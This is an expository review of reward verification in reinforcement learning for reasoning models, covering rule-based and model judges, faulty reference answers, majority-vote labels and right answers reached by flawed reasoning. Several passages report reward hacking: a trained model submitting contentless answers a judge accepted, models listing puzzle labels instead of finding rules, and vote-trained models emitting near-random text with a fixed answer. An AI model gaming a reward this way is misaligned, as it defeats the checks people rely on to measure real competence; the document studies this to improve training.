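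*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared judges across several scientific fields. Specially trained judges were the most accurate, reaching 96.48% in chemistry, but they missed too many correct answers. General-purpose models accepted a wider range of correct answers, but their precision was unstable. According to Gupta and Joshi, general-purpose models lose about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lose about 8.

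### Asking a judge only after a rule rejects

The hybrid in *From Accuracy to Robustness* works like TinyV, with a judge that checks only the solutions the rules have rejected. The paper tests the hybrid by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepscaleR, one of the four mathematics datasets.

The model averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with Math-Verify alone, and 57.3% when trained with a hybrid of Math-Verify and an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The hybrid took 25.7% more training time, but training longer with rules alone did not close the 2.3-point gap. Almost two-thirds of the gain came from two benchmarks. The score rose by 5.1 points on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and by 3.7 on Minerva Math.

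The next table shows the offline results of several hybrids alongside the scores of the models trained with them. Precision and recall are averages over the four mathematics datasets.

| Judge added to Math-Verify | Judge's recall on its own | Hybrid's recall | Hybrid's precision | Benchmark average after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.9% | 99.5% | 55.0% |
| Untrained 1.5B model | 76.1% | 95.7% | 98.0% | 57.3% |
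| The same model, fine-tuned as a judge | 90.6% | 96.8% | 98.1% | 55.6% |
| *General-Reasoner*'s 1.5B judge | 97.2% | 98.8% | 99.1% | 57.0% |

The judge with the lowest recall produced the best trained model, although that model's lead over the one trained with *General-Reasoner*'s judge is too small to mean much. Each score comes from the best checkpoint (saved version of the model) in a run. This favours every run, especially the one with the fine-tuned judge, because that run later collapsed.

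### A run in which reward rose and accuracy fell

The fine-tuned judge in that run was itself trained by self-training on rationales. Before fine-tuning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote several judgements of each answer, and the developers kept the roughly 20,000 whose verdicts matched GPT-4o's. A verdict has only two possible values, so a judgement with poor reasoning could easily pass this filter. The answers came from a capable 32-billion-parameter model, so the judge's training data probably included few that made no attempt at the problem.

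At each checkpoint during GRPO training, GPT-4o graded the model's new solutions to 1,000 training questions to test whether the reward still tracked correctness. The hybrid's reward and the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts stayed close for about 450 steps. Then the hybrid's reward jumped, while the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts did not rise with it and later fell steeply. Accuracy on the benchmarks also fell. The model had learned to submit answers with no mathematical content, which the hybrid's judge accepted. The rules did not prevent this because the hybrid passes every answer they reject to the judge, whose acceptance is final.

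The same judge failed in two further runs. On Skywork-OR1, the reward and GPT-4o's grades diverged at about step 400, and the best score was 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for rules alone. On general science, they diverged after about 200 steps. The best score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was 35.9%, slightly below the 36.4% the model scored before training.

Other judges also accept answers without content. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tried 13 kinds of fake answer on a range of judges, and one judge accepted one kind 77.9% of the time. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which Llama-3-70B accepted fake answers 80.6% of the time on average and OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6.0% of the time. They conclude that larger judges are not reliably safer. Training a judge on cut-off solutions labelled as incorrect reduced the rate to 0.1%, but only in an offline test.

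Such tests do not show whether a model will exploit a judge's weaknesses. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter judge also accepted many fake answers, yet training against it went well. The paper suggests that the model in training was too weak to find the flaw. Fine-tuning made the judge more vulnerable to most of the highlighted kinds of fake answer, but cut its acceptance rate for meaningless text from 20.8% to 10.6%. Even so, meaningless text was one of the two main ways the model later exploited the fine-tuned judge.

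The two xVerify models tested, which return only a verdict, accepted at most 1.1% of any highlighted kind of fake answer. When the 3-billion-parameter version was the judge in a hybrid, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the one based on GPT-4o's verdicts throughout training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 21.7%, compared with 20.4% with the untrained judge. The paper argues that a judge without written reasoning is safer because there is no intermediate text for an answer to influence. That may be right, but xVerify also had twice as many parameters as the judge that failed, and its training data was larger and more varied. Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model, accepted fake answers only 1.2% of the time on average even though it writes out its reasoning.

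### Why a better classifier can add little as a reward

On Chen and colleagues' main test set, the 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify classified answers with 97.3% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that replacing Math-Verify with xVerify as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

Much of the offline gap is irrelevant to mathematics training because the test set includes multiple-choice and classification questions, which Math-Verify was not designed for. Its accuracy was 53.8% on multiple-choice questions and 29.7% on classification questions. On mathematics alone, it scored 86.7% and xVerify scored 96.2%.

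Accuracy is also a poor measure of a checker when most answers in a test set are wrong. On the mathematics questions in the paper's second test set, one rule-based checker had an accuracy of 79.8% but an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 11.7%. At most 22% of the answers in that set can have been correct, so a checker could have high accuracy by rejecting nearly everything, but as a reward it would give a model almost nothing to learn from.

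Models in training also adapt to the checker. Gupta and Joshi describe models that learned to box their answers to pass Math-Verify. Once a model does this, the rules reject fewer of its correct answers and a judge has fewer errors to correct. A fixed test set, with solutions from many models in many formats, does not capture this change.

If this explanation is right, a judge should help more where rules miss more correct answers and the model cannot adapt by changing its format. The results with *General-Reasoner*'s judge are consistent with this. Adding it to Math-Verify raised scores by 2.0 points after training on DeepscaleR and by 1.9 points after training on Skywork-OR1. On general science, where Math-Verify accepted only 47% of correct answers, adding the judge raised the GPQA-Diamond score by 3.6 points, from 41.4% to 45.0%.

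The fine-tuned judge's failure points to another limit of offline accuracy. A test set of genuine attempts does not measure whether a judge accepts empty answers, but a model can produce more and more of them during training. Low accuracy still matters. Gupta and Joshi report that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse than it was before training, while those with 92% or more improved it.

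### Whether rules reject too much and judges accept too much

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a rule-based checker with a model judge on MATH-500. As Gupta and Joshi summarise the results, the rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, while the model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones. These results seem to support the view that rules err by rejecting correct answers and judges by accepting incorrect ones, although the judge had higher rates of both errors.

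If a model solves 30% of its problems, a judge with these error rates accepts about 251 correct and 235 incorrect solutions out of 1,000, so almost half of the solutions it accepts are wrong. If the model solves 90%, the judge accepts about 754 correct and 34 incorrect solutions, a precision of about 96%. A judge can therefore have high precision on a strong model's answers despite a high false-positive rate.

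The judges in *From Accuracy to Robustness* fit the generalisation less well. Of every 100 solutions that Math-Verify had rejected, about 17 were correct. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted about 8 of these (49%) and, given its precision of 68%, about 4 of the 83 incorrect ones. It therefore rejected about half of the correct solutions and accepted only about 5% of the incorrect ones. These cases were the hardest for rules, but they are also the ones that a hybrid sends to its judge.

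Gupta and Joshi accept the generalisation as a tendency but conclude that whether a checker wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects solutions depends on what it tests and who built it. Their main exception among learned checkers is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, which accepted only 2.0% of incorrect solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The incorrect solutions in that test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to spot. The trained judges that Li and colleagues tested are another exception, as they had low recall.

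Rule-based checkers can also accept too much, as when a numeric tolerance passes 10,001 for 10,000. A more serious case in the survey comes from logic puzzles in which a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the output gave each example the right label. It did this correctly, but a model could pass without finding the rule. Some models learned to list the labels one by one instead of stating a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

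## Wrong and self-generated reference answers

A checker that compares answers perfectly still gives wrong verdicts when the reference answer is wrong. It rejects every correct solution and accepts any solution that ends in the same wrong answer. Suppose the dataset gives 50 as the number of pens in 9 boxes of 5. The four sampled solutions, which end in 45, 45, 50 and 14, now get rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 0. GRPO gives the solution ending in 50 an advantage of +1.73 and the other three −0.58 each, so both correct solutions become less probable. With filtering, only the solution ending in 50 enters the training set.

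The damage from a wrong reference answer depends on how often the model's solutions reach that same answer. If the dataset gave 7,000 by mistake, probably none of the four solutions would match it. A filter would then drop the question, and GRPO would get no gradient from it, so the question would be wasted but the model would not learn a wrong answer.

### Mistakes, ambiguity and missing answers

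Some reference answers are wrong because an annotator made a mistake. Others are only one of several defensible answers to an ambiguous question. Zelikman and colleagues give an example from CommonsenseQA in which a man buys coffee and waits for his wife to arrive from France. The question asks where he might have been, and the options include an airport and a train station. The reference answer is the train station, so the checker rejects the airport, even though it is a sensible answer. STaR's rationalization step then gives the model "train station" as a hint, and a rationale for that answer can enter the training set. Rationalization can therefore add a wrong reference answer to the training data even if the model would never have produced it without the hint.

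A dataset may also store only one of several valid answers. For example, if a question asks for a prime number between 20 and 30, both 23 and 29 are correct. If the dataset lists only 23, the checker rejects 29.

*KisMATH* (2025) looked for faults in GSM8K by taking 1,000 random test questions and examining those where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the reference answer. This method misses any question where o3 gave the same wrong answer as the reference, so its count of faults is a minimum. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found invalid GSM8K questions that an earlier systematic revision had missed. The problem also occurs outside mathematics. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised fifteen popular benchmarks and describe label errors as pervasive.

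Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions about databases with reference answers written as SQL queries. A checker runs the model's query and the reference query and compares the results. For each of 600 training questions, one author proposed any correction needed and a second verified it. The table lists their result alongside other measured rates.

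| Dataset | Form of the reference | Faulty | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, test set | Number | 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions in 1,000 (2%) | *KisMATH* |
| BIRD, training set | SQL query | 372 of 600 (62%) | Zhu and Kang |
| BIRD Mini-Dev, test set | SQL query | 161 of 498 (32%) | Zhu and Kang |
| HumanEval | Computer program | 11% | Gupta and Joshi |
| PRM800K | Verdict on one step of a solution | About 20% | Gupta and Joshi |

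The dataset whose references are single numbers has the lowest error rate. A query or program can contain many more kinds of error, and a question in ordinary language may not determine exactly which query is right.

### Labels made from a model's own wrong answers

Researchers have also deliberately trained models on wrong labels. Shao and colleagues reported that, on MATH-500, RLVR with only wrong labels came within 5 points of RLVR with correct ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had generated the wrong labels as answers to DeepscaleR questions, and a checker had marked them incorrect. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of these labels and found that 8 were correct.

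They then cleaned the whole set by having GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to each question and using Math-Verify and a GPT-5 judge to compare each supposedly wrong label with that list. They also checked samples of 100 by hand. They removed the 16.4% of questions whose labels were correct, which left 12,769. These labels had been marked wrong because the reference answers were incomplete, which affected 9.0% of the set, or because the checker failed to recognize equivalent answers. If the true share of correct labels were 16.4%, a random sample of 20 would contain 8 or more only about 1% of the time, so some correct labels may remain. If so, the experiments slightly understate the harm from wrong labels.

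Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the cleaned set of wrong labels. Compared with the same model trained on correct labels, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another set of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box.

In runs that mixed correct and wrong labels, the loss grew steadily with the share of wrong ones, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang found no safe threshold, and shares of 20% to 30% caused a measurable loss. At 50%, they also tried five modified versions of GRPO, including one designed to correct for checker errors, which they supplied with the true error rate. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct labels, and none beat ordinary GRPO with the same wrong labels by more than 2 points on every benchmark.

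Such labels are harmful because the model already tends to produce them. During training, its average reward was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with correct ones. Its choice of tokens became less varied, which made it less likely to find a correct solution. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. The trained model still beat the untrained one with one attempt per question, but with several attempts it fell behind by up to 6.1 points. On AIME, its solutions averaged 932 tokens, compared with 1,343 for the model trained on correct labels.

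Labels taken from the model's own errors reward the same mistake every time. Random reward flips do less harm because they favour no particular answer and partly cancel out over many solutions. Random labels aren't always less harmful, though. When Zhu and Kang used a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as each label, the model finished 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. This may be because rare matches had too much influence. If only one solution in a group of 16 matches the label, its advantage is +3.87, however poor its reasoning.

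Ordinary human mistakes also lowered accuracy. Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the 600 BIRD questions before and after correction. Models trained on the uncorrected references scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a corrected test set. This is better evidence about real datasets than the experiments with artificial labels, although 600 questions is a small training set and few datasets have as many errors as BIRD.

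### Answer thrashing in Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 4.6 describes the effect of a wrong label on a problem that asked for the area of a triangle. The correct answer was 24, but training had mistakenly given a higher reward for 48. In its rationale, the model repeatedly calculated 24 and then wrote 48, and its final answer was 48. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and often saw it on problems with an incorrect training label. An analysis of the model's internal activity supported the view that it had memorised the wrong answer.

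Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, estimates that answer thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. Anthropic also found that thrashing can have causes other than wrong labels. The model sometimes thrashed over variable names in code, which suggests that memorised sequences of any kind can cause it. The frequency of thrashing is therefore a poor guide to how many training labels are wrong.

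### Majority votes as reference answers

Many questions have no reference answer. Zelikman and colleagues suggested sampling several solutions at a high temperature and using the most common final answer as the reference. This might let STaR run on a dataset of questions alone.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to reinforcement learning. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and the most common answer becomes the reference answer. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of those solutions. The training questions are the test questions themselves, without their original reference answers.

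The method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. It works less well on hard questions, where the model's votes are less reliable. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45.4 points on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest.

### How 37% correct labels can give 92% correct rewards

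At the start of the AIME 2024 run, the majority vote gave the right answer to only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those the true reference answers would have given. This is because a wrong solution still gets the correct reward of 0 if it differs from the wrong majority answer, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit".

Suppose a model writes ten solutions to the pens question. Two end in 50, one ends in the correct answer, 45, and the other seven end in seven different wrong numbers. The vote makes 50 the label. The two solutions ending in 50 wrongly receive a reward of 1, and the one ending in 45 wrongly receives 0. The other seven correctly receive 0, so 70% of the rewards are right although the label is wrong.

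In general, let L be the share of questions with a correct label. On the mislabelled questions, let m be the average share of solutions that match the wrong label and c the average share that are correct. If the solutions are spread evenly over the questions and the comparison works perfectly, then

share of correct rewards = 1 − (1 − L)(m + c).

With a label accuracy of L = 0.37 and 92% of rewards correct, m + c must be about 0.13, so about 13% of solutions to a typical mislabelled question either matched the wrong label or were correct. This fits Zuo and colleagues' finding that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the untrained model's predictions.

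The 92% figure overstates how informative the rewards are. The model was right only about 13% of the time, so giving every solution a reward of 0 would make about 87% of the rewards correct. The rewards of 1 matter more, because they determine which solutions become more probable. Out of 100 solutions, about 13 are correct and 8 receive the wrong reward. At most 4 of those 8 can be correct solutions that received 0, because on a mislabelled question the wrong label is at least as common as the right answer. The rewarded solutions therefore range from 9 correct and 4 wrong to 13 correct and 8 wrong, so roughly a third of them are wrong.

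On a mislabelled question, only solutions that match the wrong reference answer get a positive advantage. In the example with ten solutions, the two ending in 50 each get +2, while the correct one gets −0.5, the same as the seven other wrong ones. Training can still help overall because correctly labelled questions supply most of the rewarded solutions.

### How training on votes collapses

Lucky hits depend on the model giving varied wrong answers, but training makes its answers more alike. If every solution to a mislabelled question eventually gives the same wrong answer, every reward for that question is wrong. In the AIME run, more than 75% of rewards were correct throughout, though the share of correct labels rarely exceeded 50%.

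Drawing more solutions per question does not solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of error. The most common answer in a small sample may differ from the answer the model gives most often overall, and a larger sample reduces this error. But if the answer the model gives most often is wrong, a larger sample only makes the wrong label more certain. *SelectTTRL* (2026) warns that on hard problems, the model's solutions may agree closely on a wrong answer, which training then reinforces.

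Accuracy can collapse in longer runs. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes, with 32 solutions per question and new votes at every step. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems, accuracy on separate test questions at first rose about as fast as with true reference answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward from the votes suddenly jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

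That behaviour earns the highest possible reward, because the votes measure only whether solutions agree. Once all the solutions agree, the reward no longer pushes the model to change. The model also collapsed on the easier MATH dataset, but only after more than two passes through the data. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on just the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the model's solutions to nearly every question came to agree with each other, but the model stayed accurate. They suggest that with so few questions, the model could settle on a separate answer to each before it learned to give the same answer to all.

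They tested three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** A labelled validation set of 1% of the DAPO questions was enough to find a stopping point close to the peak.
- **Fixing the votes in advance.** The untrained model voted once on each question, and those labels stayed the same throughout training. This made training much more stable, with performance comparable to that of updated votes.
- **Using easier questions.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO delayed the collapse, and accuracy reached about the level of training on the full set with true reference answers. Selecting questions by how strongly the votes agreed worked without any reference answers.

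*Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise reports more stable training when the reward does not come directly from the current model. Fixed votes still include the untrained model's wrong answers, and Zhu and Kang found such labels harmful. But the votes differ from question to question, so a model can't earn full reward by giving every question the same answer.

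## Right answers reached by flawed reasoning

Better answer extraction, comparison or reference answers can't reduce the number of rationales that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, such as the one that contains the step 9 × 5 = 50 and still ends in 45. The number of such rationales depends on how many flawed lines of reasoning lead to the right answer and how often a model produces them.

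### How a wrong route ends at the right answer

The simplest way for a model to reach a right answer without sound reasoning is to guess correctly among a few possible answers. Zelikman and colleagues note that on CommonsenseQA, tricks such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question raise the chance of a right answer from 20% to about 30% without any reasoning.

Some questions without listed options also have few possible answers. If the answer is a day of the week, for example, an arbitrary answer is right one time in seven. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Google's mathematics model Minerva, includes some of the model's flawed solutions. In one question, a man waters his cactuses every 9 days, feeds them every 60 days, and last did both on a Tuesday. He will next do both after 180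 days, on a Sunday. Minerva calculated 90 days instead of 180, subtracted 7 for no clear reason, turned the resulting 83 days into "12 days after the next Tuesday", and still answered Sunday.

Errors can also cancel out. Another problem was to multiply sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) by sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4). Minerva wrongly treated the sum as arcsin 0.9 and the difference as arcsin 0.1, and got 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The factors are actually about 0.805 and 0.112, but their product is also exactly 0.09, because sin(x + y) · sin(x − y) always equals (sin x + sin y)(sin x − sin y).

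Other errors don't change the answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, describe a solution that needs only the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The model calculated the sum as 3.318 instead of 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted correct answers reached by flawed reasoning into six types. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward for correct final answers and had it write four solutions to each of 170 competition-style questions. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training then examined the solutions.

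| Type | Example from the paper | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked precondition | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0, but the solution is x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Rule inferred from a few cases | Finds that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct x = 1003 after confused working that does not lead there | 21 |
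| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true of the largest one | 18 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

These types differ in how far the reasoning is from valid. A solution that divides by x needs one more line to be complete, while cancelling the 6s fails for almost any other fraction. The form of a question can also let a wrong result produce the right answer by coincidence. In one of the paper's examples, the question asks for the sum of a probability's numerator and denominator. The model calculates 9/20 instead of the correct 7/22, but the sum is 29 for both.

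*Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), which studies AI tutors, recommends that question writers test whether known errors give the right answer with the chosen numbers, and change the numbers if they do. This would remove some coincidentally correct answers, but it would not address guesses or missing derivations.

### Whether miracle steps come from memory

Wang and colleagues give an extreme example of a missing derivation. Llama-3.1-70B wrote a solution in seven steps, with headings, to a question from AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The steps mention deriving a formula, simplifying it and calculating a ratio, but none of them contains this work. The solution then gives the correct answer, 245.

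To test whether their model could produce correct answers without any working, Mang and colleagues had it write only a final answer and listed its 64 most probable candidates. The list included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of questions, depending on the test set, whereas 64 blind guesses would include the correct answer to an AIME question about 6% of the time. For questions where the model had produced a miracle step, the list included the correct answer 83% of the time, compared with 63% for questions with the other types of flawed rationale.

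Mang and colleagues suggest that memorization likely contributes. The model may have seen the question and answer during its original training and recall the answer but not the derivation. They acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. The comparison may also cover few cases. If it covered the 21 miracle steps in the table, the 20-point difference amounts to about four of them.

Some of the published candidates look more like informed guesses than memories. One AIME question asks how many whole numbers up to 2024 have a certain property. The candidates include 1012, 675, 1350 and 506, which are about a half, a third, two-thirds and a quarter of 2024. The correct answer, 809, is about two-fifths of 2024, so a model that tries simple fractions could find it without having memorized it. Whether the model guesses or remembers the answer, the checker accepts it even though the rationale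 played no part in finding it.

### Commonsense rationales that do not support their answers

A rationale for a commonsense question is usually a sentence or two of argument, with no calculation to check. Zelikman and colleagues describe six ways such rationales failed in the STaR experiments despite reaching the correct answer.

- **Begging the question.** A singer on stage catches his foot on a wire and has a small what? The rationale begins by stating that the answer must be something that would cause the singer to stumble, and concludes that the answer is "stumble".
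- **Restating the question.** Asked what someone might get from learning about science, the model writes that the answer must be something one would get from learning about science, that learning about science would increase knowledge, and that the answer is therefore "increased knowledge".
- **Red herrings.** A squirrel runs up to its home, and the question asks where a small dog is likely to be barking. The model's argument for "tree" is that squirrels are not small dogs, which is true but irrelevant.
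- **No argument.** The model repeats the question as a requirement and then states the answer.
- **Claims about an invented person.** The model writes that James would feel exhilaration from heights, as if it knew him, when the argument needs a general statement about people.
- **Following the hint.** This happened when the training examples included some with the correct answer marked, which was meant to preserve the model's ability to rationalize. The model learned that the marked answer was always right. For the question about the man waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, and then answered "train station".

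In the last example, the rationale supports an option the model didn't choose. The checker accepts the solution anyway, and training then makes both the argument for the airport and the unrelated answer more likely.

A checker that reads only the option letter can miss an even plainer mismatch, between the letter and the answer written next to it. One question asks where hikers with a filtering straw expected to find germs. Before STaR training, the model answered "filtering straw (c)", although option (c) was "water" and no option mentioned a straw. The STaR paper counts this answer as correct.

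Zelikman and colleagues did not measure how common these failures were, but they asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. The workers were 30% more likely to prefer the trained model's rationales to the untrained model's. They also tended to prefer the trained model's rationales to human-written ones, though some of the human-written ones were gibberish. Such a ranking can show that rationales improved, but not what share of them was sound.

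### Higher rates on harder questions

Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected the 62-billion-parameter Minerva's solutions to 100 questions from MATH, 20 at each of five difficulty levels. They counted a solution as flawed if its final answer was correct but its reasoning was incorrect or incomplete.

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed share of correct answers | under 5% | 10% | under 5% | 15% | 30% | 8% |

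The average is low because it weights each level by how often the model was right, and the model was right mostly on easy questions. The samples were also small. The percentages are consistent with 20 correct solutions per level. If so, the 30% at level 5 represents six solutions, and the true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 54%.

The rate of flawed reasoning was higher among rare successes. Minerva wrote 256 solutions to each MATH question, and for 270 questions only one solution had the right answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected 25 of these solutions and judged 11 fully correct and 4 correct but with unexplained steps. Another 4 contained minor mistakes, 4 used a wrong method, and 2 depended on a diagram written as drawing code. They put the flawed share at roughly 30%, but the last three groups, which they label as false positives, add up to 10 of the 25, or 40%.

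A higher rate is to be expected here, because a model that almost never solves a question soundly produces few sound solutions to outnumber the lucky ones, and 256 attempts allow many lucky guesses. For the same reason, flawed solutions inflate pass@N, the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in N attempts. Minerva's pass@256 on MATH was 84.5%, and the paper's appendix gives an estimate of at least 65% with the flawed solutions excluded.

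Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models, using a reward model to choose among up to 256 solutions per question. Human annotators found flawed solutions among the chosen ones regardless of how many the model had written. The share of flawed solutions was higher on harder test sets and especially high for pass@N. Much of the apparent gap between pass@N and the chosen solutions therefore disappeared when people checked the reasoning.

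Model size did not reliably predict the share of right answers reached by flawed reasoning. On AIME, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics had a lower share than the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

Mang and colleagues had people label correct answers from two 4-billion-parameter models, one trained on final answers and one trained with a rubric reward designed to discourage miracle steps. The next table combines the labels for both models and adds the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the same solutions.

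| Test set | Correct answers | Flawed according to people | Flawed according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 316 | 44 (14%) | 94 (30%) |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 (41%) | 36 (51%) |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 107 (45%) | 122 (52%) |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 (53%) | 136 (58%) |
| All | 859 | 304 (35%) | 388 (45%) |

People judged the reasoning flawed in 152 of the 403 correct answers (38%) from the model trained only on final answers. The rate was slightly lower on AIME than on AMC, even though AIME is the harder competition, so difficulty does not explain all the variation between test sets.

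### Measurements on stronger models

Stronger models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions that their 4-billion-parameter model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. People found flaws in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers (14%), 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 (30%), 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 (42%) and 12 of o4-mini's 25 (48%). These rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary questions, because Mang and colleagues chose questions that invite flawed solutions. On one question, Gemini and Claude concluded from a repeated value, without proof, that the whole sequence was periodic.

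*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) measured how much models' accuracy drops when a solution must contain a correct proof as well as a correct final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%.

Two studies from 2026 tested newer models, partly on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 237 solutions to 79 HLE physics questions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They left out multiple-choice questions and those that could be answered from memory alone. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 (16%) contained a false statement.

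*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models reach the correct answer through a shortcut, such as guessing or numerical search, instead of the reasoning the question is meant to test. The rate was 2.2% for common problems, 28.3% for Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% for HLE. Shortcuts accounted for 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers across models, and the figure was 11.0% for Kimi K3 and 21.0% for GPT-5.5.

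Yeadon and colleagues count any false statement as a flaw, while Ren and colleagues can count a solution as flawed even when every statement in it is true. One of Ren and colleagues' examples asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues classify this as a shortcut because it replaces the intended number theory with a search. But a number has only one factorization into primes, so the matching product proves that the answer is correct. A developer who wants valid reasoning could therefore keep this solution, unless they also want a particular method.

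In other cases, the shortcut leaves the answer unsupported. Two-thirds of the physics shortcuts involved a guessed formula, and 60% of the chemistry shortcuts involved a guessed answer. Typically, the model recalled a formula or compound and checked that it fitted the information in the question, but didn't rule out alternatives.

### Whether a skipped step is an error

Both people and models leave routine steps out of their solutions, and the studies treat these gaps differently. Wang and colleagues count a solution as flawed if it omits essential steps. Yeadon and colleagues do not count a plausible claim as an error merely because its proof is missing. Lewkowycz and colleagues put unexplained steps in a separate group. They count this group as correct but note that it would lose some marks in proper grading.

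The share of right answers with flawed reasoning can change considerably depending on what counts as a flaw. Among Minerva's 25 rare successes, the share is 24% if minor mistakes are excluded, 40% if they count, and 56% if unexplained steps count too.

One reasonable test of a gap in a solution is whether a competent reader could fill it with routine work. If a question states that x is positive, a solution can divide by x without comment. Llama's solution ending in 245, however, omits the entire derivation. A gap can also hide an error. Filling the gap in Minerva's arcsine solution would require justifying a false identity, although Lewkowycz and colleagues present the solution as an example of correct reasoning with unexplained steps.

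Short solutions are hard to judge by any standard, because the model may have worked out steps that it did not write down. Mang and colleagues report that o4-mini often gave very brief or truncated reasoning, which may have contributed to its high rate.

Rules about harmless errors are also hard to apply consistently. Wang and colleagues allowed annotators to ignore minor errors that do not affect the final answer, yet their own example of a calculation error is the cube-root sum, where the mistake does not change the answer.

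### How human and model graders differ

Human graders disagree about reasoning much more than about final answers. In a pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed on whether the final answer was correct in 93% of cases and on whether the solution contained an error in 86%. They chose the same first wrong step in only 43%. In the main study, physicists and a separate panel of language models agreed on whether there was an error in 79% of the solutions that both examined. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 flawed-but-correct solutions.

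A model judge can be stricter than people. In a comparison by Mang and colleagues, Gemini caught 295 of the 304 solutions that people considered flawed, but it also rejected 93 that they considered sound. Mang and colleagues describe the judge as making very few spurious accusations, but these 93 are 24% of all the solutions it called flawed. The prompt may partly explain this strictness, because it listed six kinds of error and told the judge to look for anything imprecise. Wang and colleagues told their judges to ignore minor errors, and GPT-4o and two open models then detected flawed solutions poorly.

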